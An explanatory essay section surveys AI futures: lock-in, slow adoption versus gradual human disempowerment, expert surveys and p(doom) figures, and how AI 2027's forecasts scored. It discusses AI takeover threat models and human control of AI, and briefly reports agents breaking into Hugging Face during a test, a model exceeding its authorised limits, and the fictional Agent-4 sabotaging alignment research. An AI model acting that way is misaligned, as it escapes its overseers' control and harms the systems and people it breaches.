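The case that an end state would last is strongest for extinction, followed by rule by a small group and takeover by an AI that can preserve its goals. The last two require only one winner with a reliable way to control AI. That condition might never be met, but if it were, the usual reasons for expecting a regime to fall would be much weaker.

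Shared human control could use the same tools, but its rules are harder to design because it can't simply forbid change, as a dictator can. The rules have to be firm enough to stop a coup and flexible enough for people to correct mistakes, and a faction could try to capture any procedure for changing them. Free societies may be able to protect a few basic rules, such as a ban on any group gaining sole command of the AI, and leave everything else open to change.

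These arguments apply less well to gradual disempowerment because nobody has to plan or maintain it. The loss of human influence could become hard to reverse if AI systems owned most property and wrote most laws. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is about institutions that deliberately defend a goal, and it doesn't show that an economy without such institutions would stay in one condition for millions of years.

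The main mechanism for lock-in, enforcement by AGI, is hard to apply to a lasting limit on AI. AGI could enforce a ban on superintelligence or on certain weapons, but a ban on AGI itself would have to rely on people and weaker machines, with all the turnover, error and political conflict that have undone earlier institutions. "No takeoff" would have no enforcer. It would last only as long as the science remained too hard, and people would have strong commercial reasons to keep trying.

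## Arguments from history and economics: slow adoption and gradual loss of control

The world could avoid a takeoff even if AI kept improving, because companies, hospitals and governments might take decades to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to stay in control. Three months earlier, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had also described a future with no sudden break, but it warned that people could permanently lose control of that future.

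### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the building of applications and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each happens at its own speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan further divides adoption into early adoption and adaptation. In his example, the language model is the invention and a code editor built on it is the application. Early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes when people and organisations change how they work, which here might mean software tailored to each user.

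The last stage is usually the slowest. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. These figures come from a study by the economist Paul David, summarised in Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to become half electrified. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the factory around the flow of materials, not just replace the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

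Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI for dangerous uses. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, highlights the essay's example of a sepsis prediction tool that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's own tests. Such failures make doctors and regulators cautious, and many hospitals still rely on simple statistical methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who say AI is spreading faster than electricity did confuse deployment, which gives people access to a capability, with diffusion, which requires them to use it and change their work. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one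 on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

One of these figures also supports the case for fast adoption. According to the same guide, use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before that, users had to pick one from a menu, and OpenAI removed this barrier in a single release. Malpractice law and hospital record systems will not change that quickly, but low use today can be a poor guide to use next year.

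Adoption may also have become faster over time. According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, information technology raised productivity sooner, and by more, than steam did in its early decades, which suggests that societies have got better at using new technology. The forty-year figure comes from one historical case, and AI could easily take less time.

### Why people might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or how well it performs tasks, from its power, or how much it can change the world. A very capable system has little power if people limit what it can access. In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of directing and controlling AI. They also doubt that AI can outperform people at most tasks by as much as it does in chess. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better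 than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions could be tested and proved wrong long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look especially hard. They expect that requiring a person to approve every action would become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor, so they need forms of oversight that take little time or effort. The guide acknowledges that this argument hardly overlaps with the economic one. Someone can accept everything they say about factories and electric motors and still think that control will be difficult.

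They favour resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. They object that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe lack the kind of data insurers use to set prices, and so cannot justify drastic measures against one feared outcome. Nonproliferation also fails completely if one unapproved developer builds powerful AI. Resilience spreads defences across society, for instance by helping the operators of power grids and hospitals withstand cyberattacks from any source. But it works best against harms that people can recover and learn from, and they might not get a second chance after an AI takeover.

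Progress in 2026 has not changed their position. In February, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. In May the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI is normal, and they responded with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that governments underinvest in resilience because it requires better ordinary policymaking, while restrictions on a few companies are easier to justify. If governments keep delaying this investment, they may have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

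They had said in advance that a breakthrough in capabilities should not count against them, since they never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. This is consistent, but it means most AI news can't be used to test their view. They do name recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, as one development that would make them more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research is a step in that direction, though the loop does not yet seem to sustain itself.

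### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of improving its own design within two to ten years and become so capable that today's lists of what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits are mostly outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the need to learn from real use, and that an AI cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

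Unlike the electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to redesign the factory that uses it. If it could learn a job as a new employee does, a company could start using it without rebuilding anything, then have it plan the reorganisation. But it could not grant itself a medical licence or make a hospital change its record system, so how much these abilities would speed up adoption depends on the industry.

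AI research has unusually few of the barriers that slow adoption in other fields. The same company invents the model, builds the tools and puts them to work, usually without needing a regulator's permission. Slow adoption in medicine or air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI companies will automate their own research. An AI that became superhuman through automated research would still face those barriers elsewhere, but it would start with abilities that no hospital had yet learned to use.

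Another objection, made in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, is that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do, however long that takes. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines now do most physical work. They decline to predict what comes after, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Their view therefore fits the "no takeoff" endpoint only for the decades they discuss.

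### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin with those later stages. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well both because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and because these systems have needed human work and cooperation to function. Nobody had to design this dependence, and it is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

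In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People earn money by producing things, and their spending influences what producers make. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might also do the tasks that displaced workers would move to.

Taxes show how the resulting loss of influence could feed itself:

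1. AI takes over more work, so income moves from wages to the owners of AI.
2. The government taxes those profits and depends less on what workers pay.
3. Educating people and keeping them content matters less to its budget, so ignoring them costs it less.
4. People come to rely on government payments, which gives the government leverage over them.
5. AI companies, now the main source of revenue, press for rules that let them automate more, and the government has a financial reason to agree. More income then moves from wages to AI, as in the first step.

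This could happen while everyone gets richer. For example, imagine a country where the government taxes all income at 30%, output triples, and wages fall from 60% to 10% of output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from the owners of capital | 12 | 81 |
| Wages after tax | 42 | 21 |
| Government payments to workers | 0 | 27 |
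| Workers' total income | 42 | 48 |

Workers have 14% more to spend, but more than half of it now depends on the government's goodwill. If they all went on strike, the government would lose about 10% of its revenue, down from at least 60% before.

The best evidence for the political half of this loop comes from states that get most of their revenue from oil. These states tend to need less from their citizens and listen to them less, and they use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway, however, has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Existing democracies might therefore resist the loop better than the comparison with oil states suggests. But even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and AI could eventually replace them too.

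Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

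Using one of the three systems to check another makes people rely more on a system that faces its own pressure to replace them. The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, but the invented country does this, and its citizens become more dependent on the state. If the state regulated AI-made culture instead, it would gain power over what voters see and believe.

At first the loss might be only relative, with people rich, healthy and well entertained while AI makes most of the important decisions. Later it could become absolute, if AI companies outbid people for land and energy or stopped maintaining the supply chains that people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this path, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Wages might not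 fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model described by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. The paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction, and puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and the tax loop does not support a probability that high or dates that early.

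### Owners, voters and AI advisers

People might keep control through ownership even if nobody needed their work, because shareholders in the AI companies would receive the profits and could tell managers what to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That example shows that owners can lose power to other people, but not that they can lose it to machines. For that to happen, AI systems would have to own property themselves or run companies in ways that shareholders could no longer follow. Ownership is also very unequal, so if it did preserve human control, a small group might well rule.

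Nobody knows how well elections would protect a whole population that the state could do without. Governments work hard to please pensioners, who can vote without having a job, but those governments still rely on other people as workers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. This would be a loss only if the advice served someone other than the voters, or if voters could no longer tell whom it served.

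That makes good AI advisers the most promising answer. An adviser that was on its user's side could read the legislation, warn her that she was losing influence, and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals, but they doubt that alignment would be enough, because competition could still push people aside even if every AI followed its instructions. A company that waits for its human directors to understand each decision may lose to one that does not, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that lets it operate freely. Mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI would then be mostly stopgaps, since the more these measures reduced profits, the harder companies would try to avoid them.

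But if the advisers were as good as they are in this objection, they would also understand the trap and could help governments negotiate a way out. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on coordination failing even when everyone has excellent advice. Coordination might fail, since those who benefit from the competition would have excellent advice too. But people have sometimes limited competition that harmed them all, and better advice should make this easier.

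*Why do we need social singularity?* questions a different assumption, that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. Large numbers of people without work might riot, vote for bans or stop buying what AI companies sell, and any of these could slow investment in AI. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that in the relative stage the economy would look healthy and most people would have little to riot about. That answer works for a rich country that shares its gains, but less well on the path through mass poverty, where people would have every reason to resist while they still could.

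The two views therefore differ most on the cost of human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will employ more and more people to control AI because uncontrolled AI is unreliable and so bad for business. Kulveit and colleagues think that once AI becomes reliable, those people will be an expense that competitors can avoid. Both could be right if AI stays unreliable for some time and becomes reliable later.

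### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked for common ground with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027*. At a workshop in July 2025, participants spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the near future and found none. In November they published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted.

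Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI takes over one task, workers will probably be able to move to another, and when it automates part of AI research, some other part will hold progress back. Both sides also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal, because such an AI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

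They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies build strong AGI in the lab? | No, it needs feedback from real use, which limits the pace | Probably, and more likely than not within ten years |
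| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Outside bottlenecks hold it back | Progress speeds up dramatically |
| Can people control very advanced AI without aligning it? | Yes, and other safeguards matter more | Not reliably once it is far beyond human ability |
| Will people still be better than AI at many jobs? | Yes, for at least 50 years | Not after strong AGI |

When they wrote, both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would still look much like 2025. They also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI would beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks yet sometimes fail to book a flight. Both views therefore allow for a quiet 2028 and for saturated benchmarks, so neither outcome would prove whether AI is a normal technology.

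The statement contains little about gradual disempowerment. Both camps call the spread of AI through the economy generally good, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence through that spread. Their scenario could begin during the years that both camps expect to be normal.

### What past technologies can tell us about endings

History is useful evidence about the speed of adoption, but the answer depends on which case one picks. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison, but he gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. Many economists do not expect AI to follow the pace of earlier technologies. According to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives warned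 in July 2026 that the change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far more quickly.

Speed is a separate matter from where the process stops, as a simple formula shows. Let the share of necessary work that people still do after t years be

f + (1 − f) × exp(−kt),

where k is how fast AI spreads and f is the share that people keep permanently. If k is 0.05 and f is zero, people do 61% of the work after ten years, 14% after forty and almost none after a hundred. If f is 30%, the figures are 72%, 39% and 30%. Making k four times as large brings the forty-year figures forward to year ten, but it does not change where either path ends.

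Records of electric motors and chatbot use are evidence about k. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will keep control and Kulveit and colleagues' fear that they won't both depend more on f. The past is much less helpful for estimating f. Every earlier technology left people with plenty of work that machines couldn't do, but none of them could do most cognitive work. The Economist's *The AI boom* accepts that AI able to do almost any task would put humanity in uncharted territory, and adds that the growth that came with steam was unprecedented too. People at that time had to invent new institutions to spread its benefits.

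Even f does not determine who is in charge. People could still rule through votes and property when none of their work was necessary, or they could work all day under an AI's orders. Someone who expects AI to take fifty years to spread still has to explain why governments and companies would listen to people after those fifty years.

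## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Experts still disagree, after historical comparisons, about whether AI will displace people, so several organisations have surveyed large numbers of them. The questions are usually about dates, which people can check later. Questions about extinction or loss of control are less common, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Some published forecasts are also old enough to compare with events.

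### What surveys ask about dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

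The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that agreement happens at all. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, which gives a chance of about 60% by then, so the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, several years after the median date. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

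AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and received 1,580 usable answers after removing people invited by mistake. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

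When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey. Until somebody explains the gap, 2042 is best read as the answer to one particular wording of the question.

Analysts also have to turn the answers into a date. They fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement, so the same answers can produce different headline dates.

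Smaller surveys give much earlier dates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% of them said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. AGI in that poll meant only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

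Readers can misinterpret the numbers from even a carefully designed panel. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the answers are not probabilities of those outcomes. A panelist who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if she saw no chance of it becoming the majority view. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

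### What surveys ask about endings

In the same survey that produced the 2042 date, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%.

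The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but this may overstate the change in opinion. The mean had risen less, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The question also combines outcomes that forecasts of AI takeoff need to distinguish. It covers AI takeover, as well as gradual disempowerment if it is severe and permanent. Whether it covers rule by a small group is unclear, because some people would still hold power. Some respondents to the summit survey, which used similar wording, noticed the problem. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

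Portfolio reports that 46% of AI Impacts' respondents considered powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Around 70% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. At the summit, 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, while the average respondent wanted slightly fewer for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers suggest that many experts take rule by a small group seriously. They don't show that experts think it is more likely than AI takeover, because people may be more concerned about a danger that seems closer or more neglected.

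Other surveys measure expectations that are less directly about endpoints. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an 11% chance of mattering as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did, but an effect of that size could be wonderful or terrible. Nearly 58% of them also expected AI to benefit the United States over the next twenty years, but early benefits can precede a bad endpoint. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, most people would have said in 2029 that AI was making life better.

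The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of its respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they found acceptable. That level might be 5% for one person and one in a million for another, so this result is better evidence of their alarm than of the probability.

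### Why p(doom) figures cannot be compared

"P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. There is no agreement on what counts as doom, by when it must happen or what else to assume. In September 2026, several researchers gave their estimates after an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of these estimates, from Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), Geoffrey Irving (formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams (OpenAI). The table lists them alongside survey results.

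| Who answered | Event | Period and condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date | Median 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No period stated | About 50% |
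| Marcus Williams (reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Suppose Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%. If the risk stayed the same in every later decade, the chance of extinction before 2100 would be about 54%. If nearly all the danger lay in the next ten years, the chance would stay close to 10%. His statement is compatible with both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether he is more or less worried than the median safety leader.

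Williams's condition matters as much. If he thought governments and companies had a 50% chance of imposing rules or slowing down, and that either step would remove the danger completely, his overall figure would be 35%.

One person's estimate can differ by a factor of four depending on whether the event is AI takeover or human extinction. In a discussion of the summit survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, that takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these imply about a 9% chance of extinction, and a journalist could report either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's p(doom).

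Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The organisers had also added that AI advances would be "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked the question more than two years later. The summit has a similar selection problem, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it. One commenter estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety.

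In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm by 2030, a much lower bar than doom. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause such harm, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a single cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses would qualify.

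Averages hide how widely people disagree, even when they answer the same question. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. A commenter who examined the summit survey's results reported that the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. With disagreement that wide, at least some participants must have been badly wrong, and the medians don't show which ones.

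*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models were trained on text that includes these surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement with human researchers is not independent evidence.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the following years one by one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date might mistake it for a garbled but reasonable history. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge, but Kokotajlo did make several specific predictions, including that models would reason through intermediate steps, training runs would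 cost $100 million, and the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to have a powerful effect on politics. According to Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that such propaganda was less effective than feared. Some of the successes may also be less remarkable than they look, since a few well-informed researchers in 2021 might have found them unsurprising. The story stopped in 2026, before any takeoff, so it had no ending to score. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about later years, which eventually became *AI 2027*.

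The AI Futures Project has graded its own 2025 predictions from *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
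| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the other top American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. The team averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across them. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly would have given 75% even before the revision, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. One of the worst results, for how much AI speeds up research, came mainly from the team later lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

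At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in chips and staff. The takeoff would still be fast, and a delay of a year or two would change little else in the scenario.

The error about the lead matters more for the scenario's endings, because the committee's vote has such a large effect only if OpenBrain's rivals are well behind. The grading mentions this error in one line of its qualitative results and does not count it in the 65%.

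*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard with the same title rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade, and the grader thinks this error weakens the essay's geopolitical argument. Open models make it harder for one country or company to control AI, so the essay did best on the questions least relevant to who would hold power.

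### Where expert panels were too slow

Larger panels have tended instead to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, panelists predicted how long a coding task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

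The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, at least on benchmarks. Other forecasters have overestimated benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

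How far this should shift the panel's date for AGI depends on what benchmarks measure. If a panelist expected slower progress on coding tasks because she underestimates AI in general, 2050 is probably too late. But she might expect AI to do well at tasks with clear answers and still take decades to outperform professionals at everything else, in which case her errors so far would be little evidence about whether 2050 is wrong.

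### A disputed model and moving dates

A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published the most detailed criticism of the dates behind *AI 2027* in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the original model extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks by making each doubling time 10% shorter than the last, as in the OECD's accelerating scenario. Task length therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, however short the tasks are at the start.

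The forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on the measured starting point. Suppose that the length of tasks AI can handle first doubles in 4.5 months, that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and that AI needs 15 doublings to automate coding. It will get there in about 36 months. If it starts with tasks a billion times shorter, it needs 45 doublings but gets there in about 45 months, only nine months later. According to titotal, the forecast gave neither good evidence nor good theory for choosing that curve.

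AI 2027 acknowledged several of the errors that titotal found and changed its model, but defended the assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length has in effect an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the trend must eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't show that this will happen this decade, or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

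The team also acknowledges in the grading post that a graph it originally shared contained an error, which made the forecast look more aggressive than the model behind it. By early 2026, METR's measurements were moving at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a corrected path from the same model.

The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when work on it began. By the end of 2025, the median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone was late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. After news stories about the later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that their views had shifted gradually.

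AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, each about a year and a half earlier than before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had posted no newer revision on its blog.

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty each author reports. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's range for superintelligence ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Someone with a range that wide should expect new evidence to move the median by a year or two. Critics who treated the later dates as a retraction and supporters who treated the earlier ones as vindication both overinterpreted the changes.

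### The 2026 pauses and the vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the committee must choose whether to keep using Agent-4. Companies faced a milder version of that choice in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

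These companies did not carry on, even with rivals close behind. This is evidence against the conclusion a reader might draw from the race ending, that a company under competitive pressure will always carry on. It also supports the scenario's expectation that serious warning signs would appear before superintelligence.

The comparison is weak in other ways. The reported failures involved agents that went beyond what they were allowed to do, not an AI that sabotaged alignment research as Agent-4 did. The real pauses were short, and the companies decided on them without a government committee. A company loses much less by pausing for two weeks than by giving up a model as useful as Agent-4.

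Withholding a model from the public also differs from the decision OpenBrain's committee voted on. OpenBrain had not released Agent-4 when the committee met, and the danger came from using it inside the company. A company that withholds a model but keeps using it for research could still be on the path to the race ending.

The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks would be a necessary early step towards the treaty in *AI 2040*, but the two governments also hold talks, without result, in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The dialogue will be evidence for one scenario over the other only if it produces limits that each side can check.

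### Early milestones and endings

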